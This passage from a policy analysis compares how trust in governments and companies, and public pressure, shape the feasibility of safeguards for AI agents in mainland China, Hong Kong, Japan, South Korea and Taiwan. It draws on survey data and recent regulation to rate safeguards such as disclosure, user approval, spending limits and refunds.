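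| Mechanism | High-trust society | Low-trust society |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | People feel protected already and ask for little more | People ask for more rules |
| Reinforcement | People ask for more rules because they expect rules to work | People expect little from rules, so they ask for fewer or protect themselves |

Both mechanisms can operate at once, partly because trust in companies and trust in government have different effects. The value of the refund law to a traveller depends on how much she expects to lose without it and how much of that loss she expects it to prevent:

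Value per trip = chance of a loss × size of the loss × share of losses the law prevents

If a traveler distrusts agent companies, she might put the chance of losing NT$30,000 at one in 100, an average loss of NT$300 a trip. If she trusts them, she might put it at one in 1,000, or NT$30 a trip. She might expect the law to prevent 60% of losses if she trusts the government to enforce it, and 10% if she doesn't.

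| Value of the law per trip | Trusts the government | Distrusts the government |
|---|---|---|
| Distrusts companies | NT$180 | NT$30 |
| Trusts companies | NT$18 | NT$3 |

If the law added NT$20 to the price of each trip, only people who distrusted companies would support it, and those who also trusted the government would support it most strongly. If the law cost nothing, people would support it whether or not they trusted companies or the government, so the results of a poll that mentioned no cost couldn't distinguish these four groups.

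Trust in government could also make the traveller less afraid of a loss. Suppose she distrusts companies but thinks officials supervise them well enough to cut the chance of a loss from one in 100 to one in 500. Her expected loss falls to NT$60, and the law is worth NT$36 to her, close to the NT$30 it is worth to someone who distrusts both companies and government. A survey might then find that trust in government had almost no effect on support for the law, when it had two large effects that cancelled out.

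### Trust in government, courts and police

The Asian Barometer is the best source on general trust because it uses probability samples and interviews most respondents face to face. Interviewers name institutions and ask how much the respondent trusts each. In the fourth wave, from 2014 to 2016, people could answer "a great deal", "quite a lot", "not very much" or "none at all". There was no middle option, so even hesitant respondents had to lean toward trust or distrust.

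The latest interviews in the five societies range from 2019 to 2024. The Asian Barometer lists sixth-wave fieldwork in South Korea and Taiwan in 2022, Japan in 2023 and Hong Kong in 2024. It gives no sixth-wave date for mainland China, where the latest interviews took place in the second half of 2019. By March 2026 it had released the sixth-wave data for Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, but did not list Hong Kong among the releases.

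The table uses words rather than numbers for levels of trust because the levels come from different years. Those for Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are from the fourth wave, so they are about ten years old.

| Institution | Mainland China (to 2019) | Hong Kong (2016–2021) | Japan (2014–16) | South Korea (2014–16) | Taiwan (2014–16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National or city government | Trusted by a large majority | Trusted by a minority | Trusted by a minority | Trusted by a minority | Trusted by a minority |
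| Courts | Trusted by most | Falling | High | Between Japan and Taiwan | Low |
| Police | Trusted by most | Fell sharply in 2019 | Trusted by most | Trusted by most | Trusted by most |
| Civil service | Trusted by most | – | Low | Low | Low |

More than 80% of people in mainland China have typically told interviewers that they trust the central government. The police were the only one of these institutions that most people trusted in all three democracies. Trust in the courts was also high in Japan, but in Taiwan it was low and had been falling since the early 2000s.

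*Trust in the courts of Hong Kong* (2026) traces judicial trust through five waves of the survey, showing a rise until 2012 and a decline from 2016 to 2021. Trust in the police fell much faster. In October 2019, during the mass protests, about half the respondents in a Chinese University of Hong Kong poll gave the police zero out of ten.

Some of this trust changes quickly. After the Fukushima nuclear disaster in 2011, trust in Japan's government fell to a record low, although trust in its other institutions barely changed. In South Korea, a wiretapping and bribery scandal in 2005 damaged trust in nearly every institution. In all three democracies, people's trust in the courts, police and civil service depended more on their views of the economy and the current government than on lasting values or trust in other people, though the difference was smallest in Japan.

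If trust replaces the demand for safeguards, that demand should rise after a scandal and fall in a boom. A government that relied on its popularity to drop a rule could find that people wanted the rule back a year later. South Korea has removed two presidents from office since the fourth wave, so its old figures are an especially poor guide to how protected people there feel now.

### Trust to regulate AI

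In early 2025 Pew asked people how much they trusted their own country, the United States, the European Union and China to regulate AI effectively. The table gives the percentages Poushter and colleagues report, where "trust" combines the answers "a lot" and "some".

| Regulator | Japan: trust | Japan: little or no trust | Japan: not sure | South Korea: trust | South Korea: little or no trust | South Korea: not sure |
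|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 41 | 39 | 21 | 55 | 29 | 15 |
| United States | 41 | 32 | 27 | 58 | 26 | 16 |
| European Union | 43 | 21 | 37 | 53 | 24 | 24 |
| China | 7 | 73 | 20 | 21 | 62 | 17 |

People in Japan were almost evenly split on whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI, but those with an opinion about the EU trusted it by two to one. The EU has a much stricter AI law than Japan, so this could support the reinforcement view that people trust regulators who regulate. However, more than a third of people in Japan weren't sure about the EU. Poushter and colleagues also found that people's trust in the EU to regulate AI closely followed their general opinion of it, and many of them may know little about its rules.

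South Koreans trusted their own country more than people in Japan trusted theirs, despite a political crisis. South Korea's parliament had impeached the president in December 2024, and the Constitutional Court removed him on 4 April 2025, during Pew's interviews, which ran from 8 January to 26 April. Many South Koreans may have been thinking of ministries and regulators rather than whoever was in charge at the time.

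South Koreans are also more enthusiastic about AI, and enthusiasts are more trusting. In South Korea 66% of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted their country to regulate it, compared with 55% of those who were equally excited and concerned and 40% of those who were mainly concerned. In Japan the figures were 52%, 42% and 32%. To see how much this matters, suppose Japan had South Korea's mix of excited, ambivalent and concerned people, but each group kept its Japanese level of trust:

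(0.22 × 52) + (0.61 × 42) + (0.16 × 32) ≈ 42%

That is only a point or two above Japan's actual figure, so enthusiasm explains very little of the 14-point gap. South Koreans trust their country more than people in Japan trust theirs, even when they feel the same way about AI.

Ipsos found the same gap in 2025 with a different question. According to Stanford HAI, 46% of South Koreans and 32% of people in Japan trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with an average of 54% across the countries surveyed. The South Korean and Japanese figures are each nine points lower than Pew's, perhaps because some people trust "Japan" to manage a technology but hesitate when a pollster mentions its government. Ipsos also used online panels, while Pew telephoned people at random. Stanford HAI's chart doesn't include mainland China.

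Headlines about Pew's 2026 survey are easy to misread. *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, reports that people in 12 countries and regions trusted China most. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) gives medians of 43% for China, 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU, but these cover seven middle-income countries and so exclude Japan and South Korea, which are high-income. Neither outlet gives a figure for Japan or South Korea, and the 2025 results are a better guide to opinion there.

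Trust in foreign regulators matters because many people in Japan use American AI tools, and a traveller's AI agent might deal with companies in several countries. A certificate from an American or European regulator might reassure a fair number of Japanese customers, but one from a Chinese regulator would reassure very few.

### Trust in companies and support for disclosure

Ipsos asked in 2026 whether people trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data. In mainland China 73% did, compared with 36% in South Korea and 30% in Japan. The table shows these figures beside support for disclosure. The last two rows subtract each country's average agreement score, to correct roughly for differences in how readily people agree with survey statements.

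| Measure | Mainland China | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust companies to protect their data (%) | 73 | 36 | 30 |
| Want companies to disclose AI use (%) | 86 | 84 | 68 |
| Trust in companies, corrected | 11 | −21 | −9 |
| Support for disclosure, corrected | 24 | 27 | 29 |

The uncorrected figures fit reinforcement, since the most trusting public is also the keenest on disclosure and the least trusting is the least keen. After the correction, China has the most trust and the least demand, which fits substitution, but Japan has more trust and slightly more demand than South Korea, which does not. The corrected figures for disclosure also differ by at most five points, so chance could explain their order.

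The correction is probably too large for comparisons between Japan and South Korea. Applied to Ipsos's question about trust in government, it would eliminate South Korea's lead. But Pew found a lead of the same size using a question that didn't ask people to agree with a statement, so a habit of agreeing is unlikely to explain the lead.

Comparing China and South Korea depends much less on the correction, because their average levels of agreement are similar. Trust in companies differs by 37 points between the two countries, while support for disclosure differs by two. Trust in companies therefore seems to make little difference to support for a safeguard that places almost no burden on users, as the refund law example would suggest.

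People's views on regulation better fit the idea that trust in institutions replaces the demand for safeguards. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, people in mainland China were much more satisfied with existing rules than people in Japan or South Korea, and Chinese demand for AI regulation was among the lowest of the countries surveyed. But this evidence is weaker because the Chinese sample included many graduates.

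Three societies are too few to settle the matter, even if the figures are accurate. Two rankings of three societies will be identical or exactly reversed a third of the time by chance, so one mechanism or the other could easily appear to fit perfectly. Adding Hong Kong and Taiwan would help, but not enough. If the two rankings of five societies matched except for one swapped pair of adjacent ranks, a match at least that close, or an equally close reversal, would still occur by chance about one time in 12.

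The societies also differ in many ways besides trust, such as whether the law already requires labels on AI-generated content.

### Studies of individuals

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing people who live under the same government and laws. *Regulation and Distrust* (2010), by the economists Philippe Aghion, Yann Algan, Pierre Cahuc and Andrei Shleifer, does this with surveys from many countries. It finds that people who distrust others want more government regulation, and argues that this can be true even where people know the government is corrupt. Its explanation is that people want the state to restrain businesses they expect to behave badly. This is evidence for substitution, although it concerns trust in other people rather than in government.

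A study of fossil fuel taxes in 23 European countries is better evidence for reinforcement. In 2019, Malcolm Fairbrother, Ingemar Johansson Sevä and Joakim Kulin reported that belief in climate change and concern about it were associated with more support for these taxes mainly among people who trusted politicians and political institutions. Someone who worries about a danger may still refuse to pay for a policy if she thinks the government will waste the money.

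The two findings are compatible, and together they suggest that people are most likely to accept a costly safeguard when they distrust the companies it restrains and trust the officials who enforce it. Neither study was about AI, and the European one may not apply to Taiwan or Japan.

The individual-level data on AI in East Asia don't yet show whether people who trust institutions want fewer safeguards. Pew's results link trust in regulators to excitement about AI, but Pew didn't ask the same people which safeguards they wanted. The statistical model by Gillespie and colleagues predicts how far people accept AI, not how much protection they ask for. A person might readily accept agents because she trusts the law, and still want the law to be stricter.

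An experiment could measure the effect of trust more directly. Researchers could tell a random half of 2,000 South Koreans about the privacy regulator's large fine on Coupang, then ask everyone whether they would support a law that guaranteed refunds for an agent's mistakes but added 2,000 won to each booking. The news should reduce support for the law if trust replaces the demand for safeguards, because people would feel that the regulator already protected them, and increase support if trust reinforces that demand. The difference between the two halves would have a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points.

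The researchers would also need to ask people how likely they think a loss is and how well they expect the law to work. Without those answers, a result of zero could mean either that trust had no effect or that two effects had cancelled each other out.

### Whether trust means the same thing everywhere

In a democracy, people may distrust the government simply because their party lost the last election. Poushter and colleagues found that in most of the countries they surveyed, supporters of the governing party were more likely than others to trust their country to regulate AI. Some of the distrust of Taiwan's government is probably ordinary political opposition, which needn't stop people from relying on a consumer law. People in mainland China can't express opposition by voting for another party, and they may take a question about trusting the government to be about loyalty or good intentions.

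*The structure of trust as a reflection of culture* examines trust in 21 relationships and institutions in mainland China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and groups those that the same people tend to trust or distrust. In mainland China, trust in the central government fell into a different group from trust in the lower bodies that carry out its policies. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan shared another pattern, which partly resembled both mainland China's and one found in Western countries. Mainland China had the largest share of highly trusting people, and Taiwan was the least trusting of the four.

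Averaging trust across institutions can therefore hide differences that matter for safeguards. Suppose a woman in Shenzhen rates the central government four out of four and her local officials two, while a woman in Osaka rates both her national and local governments three. Their averages are the same, but the woman in Shenzhen may welcome a strict rule from Beijing and doubt that anyone nearby will deal with her complaint. That doubt gives her good reason to want a confirmation step as well.

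Research on China's social credit systems, which rate or blacklist people and companies for their conduct, suggests that trust in the central government can increase demand for control. In a 2018 online survey of 2,209 people in China by the political scientist Genia Kostka, 80% approved of these systems. Kostka argues that many people saw them as a way to fill gaps in regulation and make others behave honestly. The survey may overstate approval, because criticising a state programme can feel unsafe.

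Fear probably inflates reported trust in companies less than it inflates reported trust in the government. Even if it inflated trust in companies by 25 points, roughly the gap that list experiments found for support for the government, the Chinese figure would fall from 73% to 48%, still 12 points above South Korea's. Sampling bias could account for some of the remaining difference.

The Hong Kong figures are harder to interpret because the Asian Barometer's interviews there, held from October 2019 to January 2021, began during the protests and ended after the national security law took effect. If some later respondents hid their distrust of the courts, trust fell more than reported. But government supporters may also have lost trust, since some accused judges of being too lenient with protesters. *Trust in the courts of Hong Kong* reports that the link between trusting the courts and holding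 democratic values weakened over the period, so two people who gave the same answer could have had different complaints.

The 2024 interviews in Hong Kong took place a few months after the city adopted another security law. The higher trust recorded in them could mean people had regained confidence in the courts or had become more careful about what they told interviewers. A list experiment on trust in the courts would help distinguish between these explanations.

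### Trust and the kind of safeguard

People who distrust institutions may ask for more rules or give up on protection, but they can also protect themselves. Trust in Hong Kong's government was very low in early 2020, yet by mid-February about 98% of adults there told researchers they wore masks when they went out because of the new coronavirus. The government first made masks compulsory on public transport five months later. Memories of the 2003 SARS outbreak are probably the main reason people acted so quickly, but their behaviour shows that a public can take strong precautions without trusting the authorities.

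Sumsub's survey suggests that something similar may apply to agents. Users operate approval themselves, while a "verified agent" label depends on an outside body. The label was more popular than approval on the mainland but not in Hong Kong, and the difference between the two gaps is:

(82 − 73) − (74 − 78) = 13 points

If Sumsub's sample was split evenly among its three societies, the margin of error is about nine points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Respondents in both places also answered the same two questions, so the comparison is much less affected by the label question being easier to agree with.

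Trust is only one possible reason for the difference. People on the mainland are used to proving their identity online, which may make a label seem more natural to them. Respondents also weren't told who would issue the label. Those in Hong Kong might have reacted differently to a label from their bank than to one from the government.

Trust in particular institutions could affect the design of liability rules. If an agent booked the wrong flight and its provider refused a refund, a law that left the customer to sue might reassure many people in Japan, where courts have been among the more trusted institutions. In Taiwan, where trust in the courts has been low, a traveller might feel safer if the card company had to refund her first and then recover the money from the provider.

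## Whether public opinion shapes the rules in each political system

Public anger has changed technology rules in South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and, at least once, mainland China. That anger usually followed a visible harm or a daily nuisance, and AI agents haven't yet caused either on a large scale. Officials, judges and companies have therefore written most of the rules on agents with little public pressure. This fits the state-led view for now, but a scandal could change that.

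### How an opinion becomes a rule

An opinion can become a rule only if people care about the issue enough for politicians to notice. Someone with influence, such as a minister, legislator or judge, must then propose something specific, and those it would burden must lose the argument or accept a compromise.

Getting people to lobby is often the hardest part of turning public opinion into rules. Suppose Taiwan considers a law that would make agent companies refund wrongful payments. It would save each of five million users NT$150 a year, or NT$750 million in total, and cost five companies NT$100 million each, or NT$500 million in total. Users would gain more than the companies would lose, but few users would spend an afternoon lobbying for NT$150, while each company could sensibly spend millions to stop the law. The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why small groups whose members each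 have a lot at stake so often beat large groups whose members each have little at stake. The political scientist James Q. Wilson later pointed out that large groups sometimes win anyway, usually when a scandal helps a politician or campaigner rally them.

A compulsory confirmation step has a different problem, because much of its cost falls on the people who asked for it.

### How much AI matters to the public

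In the Public First poll of June 2026, just over a third of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. GZERO Media reports that this put AI ahead of immigration and energy security. Japan was one of the 15 countries, but GZERO Media gives no separate figure for it. The poll did not cover South Korea, Taiwan or Hong Kong, and Chen (2026), in *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*, notes that it did not cover China either.

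Ipsos' *What Worries the World* (2026) found that inflation was Japan's leading worry in June 2026, but only 34% of people named it, compared with 63% in Singapore. No single issue dominates in Japan, so concern about AI might not need to be very widespread to attract attention. The two polls can't show where AI would rank, though, because Ipsos asks about present worries and Public First asked about the next five years.

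Job losses were among the most common fears in the Public First poll, so a politician responding to it would be more likely to propose retraining for office workers than refunds for flights that AI agents booked incorrectly.

Politicians can also respond to interest in AI without offering any protection. Lee Jae-myung won South Korea's 2025 presidential election after promising 100 trillion won of investment in AI. A candidate could instead have campaigned on South Koreans' fears about jobs and inequality.

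### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The country was the second jurisdiction, after the European Union, to adopt a comprehensive AI law (Yoo, 2026, *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*). Companies must tell users in advance when a product relies on generative or "high-impact" AI, and must label output that people could mistake for reality. High-impact AI covers sensitive uses such as hiring, medical care and loan screening, where companies have further duties, including human oversight. Hotel booking is not on the list, so the provider of an AI travel agent probably has few duties to its customers beyond giving this notice.

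A company that fails to label generative AI could be fined up to 30 million won (about US$20,400), according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI*. The privacy regulator's fine on Coupang was about 20,000 times as large. *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists refusing a government inspection among the other offences. But the science ministry has put off investigations and fines for at least a year except in unusual cases, according to the US International Trade Administration. Ordinary fines are therefore unlikely before late January 2027.

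South Korea's parliament passed the AI Act by 260 votes to one in December 2024, during a political crisis. Civil society groups such as People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy wanted bans on the most dangerous uses and stronger rights for people harmed by AI. Start-ups warned about the burden of complying, and they got more of what they wanted. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the grace period as having an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

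Public opinion mattered much more when the harm was obvious. In August 2024 South Koreans learned that users of the messaging app Telegram were sharing fake sexual images of women and girls, many of them made from photos of classmates. By the end of September parliament had made it a crime even to possess or watch such images. The bill passed easily because the public was outraged, both main parties wanted to act and no respectable industry defended the images. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* presents that Act partly as a response to such harms.

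Parliament has kept revising the Act, mostly to promote AI. It approved the first amendment before the law took effect, according to *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved* (Yoo, 2025). *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (이데일리, 2026) reports that since 21 July 2026 public bodies have had to consider AI products first when they buy, and that companies still find the test for high-impact AI unclear.

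Legislators proposed nine more amendments between 22 June and 3 August (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One, from Kim Hyun of the governing Democratic Party and 11 others, would make companies set limits on an agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to other systems. Another would remove the labelling requirement for minor edits such as colour correction. Kim's bill could plausibly become law, because the presidential AI committee decided on 6 November to amend existing laws before writing new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). But most members' bills never pass, and there is little sign of a public campaign for this one.

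### Japan

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, contains no fines. It asks companies to cooperate with government policy. If AI harms people's rights, the government can investigate and offer guidance or advice. Ministries also publish detailed voluntary guidelines for businesses. A company that ignores these measures risks bad publicity and perhaps a stricter law later.

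Keidanren, Japan's main business lobby, preferred guidelines to binding rules, and officials were already leaning that way. Newspaper publishers campaigned for better protection of their articles. No similarly influential group appears to have campaigned about agents that spend consumers' money. Most people in Japan want AI regulation, but with no organisation pressing for a particular clause, ministers could satisfy them with a law that provided for a headquarters and a plan.

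The government uses its mild powers when an AI product causes alarm. In January 2026 it asked the social media company X to stop its chatbot Grok from producing sexualised images of real people.

A Japanese case from the early 2000s is more relevant to agents. Thieves copied bank cards and emptied their owners' accounts, and banks often refused to refund the victims. After a public outcry, parliament passed a law in 2005 that made banks cover withdrawals with counterfeit cards unless the customer had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. There were many sympathetic victims, and the banks could afford to pay. A wave of wrongful payments by agents might lead to a similar law.

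Japanese ministers have also held out against public opinion. In 2023 officials admitted that some people's health records had become linked to strangers' My Number identity cards. Polls showed that most people wanted to delay or cancel the plan to replace health insurance cards with My Number cards. The government kept its December 2024 deadline but agreed to send certificates to people who didn't use the new card. The difference may be that refunds put the cost on banks, while a delay would have damaged a programme on which ministers had staked their reputations. Japan's leaders have now staked their reputations on AI too, by promising that almost everyone will use it.

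### Taiwan

Taiwan's legislature passed an AI Basic Act in December 2025, and it took effect the following month. The Act sets out principles, including human autonomy, privacy, transparency and accountability, and requires ministries to bring their laws into line with them. It also calls for clear responsibility for high-risk uses and for some form of compensation or insurance. But it imposes no fines, and it doesn't entitle a traveller to a refund if her AI agent books the wrong flight. Whether she gets one will depend on rules that ministries still have to write.

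Legislators from several parties wrote their own drafts, and much of the argument was about which ministry should be in charge. Human rights groups complained that the government's draft put developing AI ahead of protecting people.

Public opinion had a clearer influence on Taiwan's law against online fraud. Scammers had been using AI-generated videos of celebrities to advertise fake investments on Facebook and other sites. In March 2024 the digital ministry texted 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers to ask for views, then brought together 447 volunteers to discuss the problem online in small groups. Large majorities favoured making platforms responsible for verifying their advertisers. In July the legislature passed a law that required this and made advertisements disclose AI-generated people.

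The ministry has enforced the disclosure rule. In 2025 it fined Meta, the owner of Facebook, NT$1 million and later another NT$15 million for failing to disclose enough about advertisers. The fines are trivial for Meta, but they show that Taiwan can penalize a foreign company for breaking such a rule.

A supporter of the state-led view could reply that the ministry organised the discussion, chose the topic and probably wanted these powers already. The volunteers may have given officials political cover more than they changed officials' minds. A better example of officials changing course came in January 2021, when the government suspended its plan for electronic identity cards after researchers and privacy campaigners objected. The campaigners were a small, expert group, so the case shows the influence of organised critics more than that of average voters.

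### Mainland China

China has more official documents on agents than any of the other four, although it has no general AI law. On 8 May 2026 the internet regulator, the planning commission and the industry ministry issued joint guidelines, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a translation. The guidelines divide decisions into those only the user can make, those that need the user's authorisation and those an agent can make alone. Users keep the right to know what the agent does and the final say over it. In sensitive sectors, regulators can require companies to register agents, test them and recall faulty ones. For office work and entertainment, the guidelines rely mainly on companies to check themselves.

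The industry ministry made part of this more concrete on 6 November, with a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices with pre-installed agents. National Business Daily's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) reports that manufacturers must test how the agent works with the device and assess the risk of fraud before the device can get its network licence. Each agent should also have a unique identity code. 人民网, the website of the Communist Party's main newspaper, compares this to requiring a worker to hold a licence in *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体，要“持证上岗”了* (2026).

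The notice also encourages app developers to declare whether they allow agents to operate their apps, according to Xinhua's *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026). This permission was the main issue in the dispute over the Doubao phone. A bank or shopping platform will now have a formal way to refuse an agent, even if the customer wants to use one.

In July, a group of internet companies including Baidu signed a pact on agents and personal data, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) reports that Tencent, Alibaba, Huawei and others followed with a broader one in November. Its eight commitments include protecting users' rights. The signatories invited the public to monitor them, but wrote the commitments themselves. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which covers agent risks, is not mandatory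 either, although a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) expects regulators to use it as a benchmark.

Officials also have a strong reason not to slow the adoption of agents. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* sets a target of more than 90% use of agents and new smart devices by 2030, according to Xinhua's *智能体加速落地，“数字员工”走进千行百业* (2026).

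Public concern is easier to find in the courts. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued guidance on AI disputes. People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) describes how the court wrote it. The drafters consulted local courts, industry representatives, scholars and government departments, a list that doesn't include consumer groups. But senior judges asked them to add a passage on using AI to imitate dead people, which had become a hot topic among the public. The judges also wanted to curb AI companies' pursuit of profit and make them take more responsibility for safety.

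Under the guidance, however, a company is liable only if it was at fault, unless another law provides otherwise, as People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026) explains. A user whose agent paid for the wrong hotel would usually have to show that the provider was at fault, which is hard if only the provider has the activity log. The user might do better if a court treated the agent as a defective product, because Chinese law makes producers liable for defects without proof of fault.

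Users fared worse in a dispute over AI characters. New rules that took effect on 15 July cover AI that imitates a human personality for emotional conversation. Tencent had already removed a feature for creating such characters in June, and users protested at losing their chat histories. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen still switched off their own versions in July, according to China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026). Doubao let users see their old data until October, perhaps because of the complaints about Tencent, but the rules took effect on schedule. These characters chat instead of carrying out tasks, so the rules don't directly affect an agent that books travel.

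### Hong Kong

Hong Kong has no law specifically about agents. PCPD (2026), guidance from the city's privacy commissioner, explains how the existing privacy law applies to them. It advises organisations to give an agent only the access it needs, keep a log of what it does and have a person control irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as sending personal data to someone else. An organisation can't avoid responsibility by blaming its agent. The guidance is not law, but Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data privacy* describes it as a signal of what the commissioner will accept as compliance.

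The commissioner had warned about OpenClaw and similar tools in March, according to Freshfields' *Agentic AI security risks*. Digital Watch's *Hong Kong checks AI privacy compliance across sectors* reports that earlier checks on how 60 organisations used AI found no breach of the privacy law.

Financial regulators have gone further on some points, though their main circulars concern generative AI and predate the spread of agents. In August 2024 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority told banks to keep a person involved in the early use of generative AI with customers, and to let customers opt out or ask for human help where feasible. In November 2024 the Securities and Futures Commission classed investment advice from generative AI as high-risk and required extra checks. Banks and brokers need licences from these regulators, so they have good reason to follow even informal instructions.

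There is little sign that public opinion led to the guidance on agents. In PCPD's *Privacy Commissioner's Office (1) Follows up on Three Cases* (2026), the commissioner explains the guidance by citing China's five-year plan and the Hong Kong government's policy of promoting AI. The security checklist draws on a mainland standard published a month earlier. The commissioner also hoped the guidance would help people use agents "with confidence and trust", which is the reasoning of the assurance view.

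Voters in Hong Kong directly elect only 20 of the 90 legislators, and candidates must first pass official vetting. Even so, public opposition stopped a plan to charge households for rubbish by making them buy special bags, under a law passed in 2021. Residents, restaurants and cleaners complained about the cost and bother, and a trial went badly. After several delays, the government shelved the scheme in May 2024. A rule requiring people to confirm an AI agent's actions could meet the same reaction if it interrupted them as often as the rubbish charge would have.

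### Whether governments give way

Experiments in mainland China have measured how officials respond to complaints. In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent requests for help to the websites of 2,103 county governments. Each request described financial difficulty and asked how to get welfare payments. The researchers randomly varied one sentence, which threatened to organise a group protest, threatened to complain to higher officials, mentioned loyalty to the Communist Party or was left out.

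About a third of counties replied to the plain request. Either threat raised the reply rate by roughly eight to ten percentage points, while a claim of loyalty made no clear difference. With about 525 counties in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about six points, so the threats' effect is unlikely to be due to chance. County officials seem to respond to the risk of trouble, whether from protests or from their superiors.

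*Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, a 2024 paper by Mark Buntaine, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, measured what officials did as well as what they wrote. Volunteers complained about factories that had broken pollution limits. They complained about some factories, chosen at random, publicly on the social media site Weibo, and about others privately to the authorities or the company. Public complaints to regulators cut later violations by about 62%, and private ones had a smaller effect. Regulators also made more effort when the researchers added likes and shares to a post.

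These results are evidence against a strong form of the state-led view, in which officials can ignore the public entirely. But the volunteers asked regulators to enforce limits that Beijing had already set, and the welfare applicants asked about a benefit that already existed. Neither study shows that complaints change the rules. A traveller in Shenzhen who posts on Weibo about a wrongful payment might well get her money back and still have no influence over whether her bank's app accepts agents.

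The Chinese government has occasionally withdrawn a rule. In 2009 the industry ministry ordered manufacturers to supply filtering software called Green Dam with every new computer from 1 July. Internet users mocked it, and researchers found security holes that could let attackers take over a machine. The ministry postponed the order the day before it was due to take effect, and later dropped it for home computers. Computer makers and the American government had objected too, so it's impossible to tell how much the users' anger contributed.

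South Korea's AI textbooks are a better test of the state-led view in a democracy. President Yoon Suk Yeol's government planned to put textbooks with AI tutoring into classrooms from March 2025. In 2024 more than 50,000 people petitioned parliament against the plan, and many parents and teachers worried about screen time and children's data. Publishers had invested heavily and wanted the plan to go ahead. In December parliament voted to take away the books' official status. The acting president vetoed that law, but the education ministry made the books optional for the first year, and only about a third of schools adopted them. After a change of government, parliament passed a similar law in August 2025.

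The government committed to the plan, the public objected and the plan collapsed, which shouldn't happen if the state-led view is right. The case is an imperfect test, because Yoon had imposed martial law in December 2024 and lost power as a result, and the opposition already controlled parliament. But the petition came months before the crisis, and schools that could have used the books chose not to.

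Hong Kong's rubbish charge is, in one respect, stronger evidence against the state-led view, because the government gave way without any risk of losing an election. Japan's My Number card supports that view, even though Japanese voters can remove a government. Whether a government faces elections is therefore a poor guide to whether it will yield. Governments seem more likely to yield when a rule affects people every day and needs their cooperation. A check before every payment would do both, but a technical standard for agents, which most people will never hear about, does neither yet.

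### Which safeguards are politically feasible

A safeguard is politically feasible if a government can adopt it, enforce it and keep it in place. The ratings below are the author's judgement, based on public support, organised opposition and the state's capacity to enforce the safeguard. "High" means no serious obstacle, "medium" means one, and "low" means at least two. Where nobody has measured public support, the rating depends on the other two factors.

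Enforcement is easiest where an agent needs a business the government already supervises. A company in California can ignore a ministry in Taipei, but its agent can't pay for a hotel unless the customer's bank or card company approves the payment. Regulators could therefore apply spending limits and some confirmation steps to foreign agents without regulating them directly, but they have no similar way to make a foreign provider answer the phone.

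Approval here means approval only of expensive or irreversible actions. A rule that covered every payment would rate lower everywhere.

| Safeguard | Mainland China | Hong Kong | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | High: labels on AI content are already compulsory | Medium: the privacy commissioner recommends openness, but no law makes agents identify themselves | Medium: most people favour it, but the AI law has no fines | High: it is already law and very popular, although fines have yet to start | High: a similar rule for advertisements works, and the ministry has fined Meta |
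| Approval of costly or irreversible actions | High: national policy gives users the final say, and most people want to approve actions | Medium: support is strong, but the guidance on agents is not binding | Medium: card companies could require it, but ministers want agents to spread quickly | Medium: a bill on agents' permissions exists, but start-ups dislike new duties | Medium: shoppers expect to confirm purchases, but ministries have yet to write rules |
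| Spending limits | High: a few payment apps could apply them to almost everyone | High: the banking regulator can instruct banks directly | High: card companies already set limits, so few would object | High: banks already limit transfers, and users are used to it | High: banks and card companies could apply them to foreign agents too |
| Verified identity | High: officials already want a unique code for each agent, and the idea is popular | Medium: people like the idea, but may distrust a label from the government | Medium: payment companies could run it, but a state scheme might revive anger over My Number | Medium: the technology is familiar, but people remember the hated certificates | Medium: advertisers already face identity checks, but privacy campaigners stopped the electronic identity card |
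| Access to a person | Medium: the state could order it, but platforms would resist paying for staff | Medium: banks already have to offer it where practicable, but other companies don't | Low: labour shortages make staff expensive, and the AI law has no fines | Medium: large companies could afford it, but start-ups would object | Medium: local companies could comply, but foreign providers would be hard to police |
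| Refunds for wrongful payments | Medium: judges want providers to take more responsibility, but users usually have to prove fault | Low: companies would resist the cost, and few legislators depend on consumers' votes | Medium: the 2005 law on bank cards is a good precedent, but providers would resist the cost | Medium: anger over data breaches would help, but the government is wary of burdening start-ups | Medium: the AI Basic Act supports compensation for high-risk uses, but may not cover shopping |
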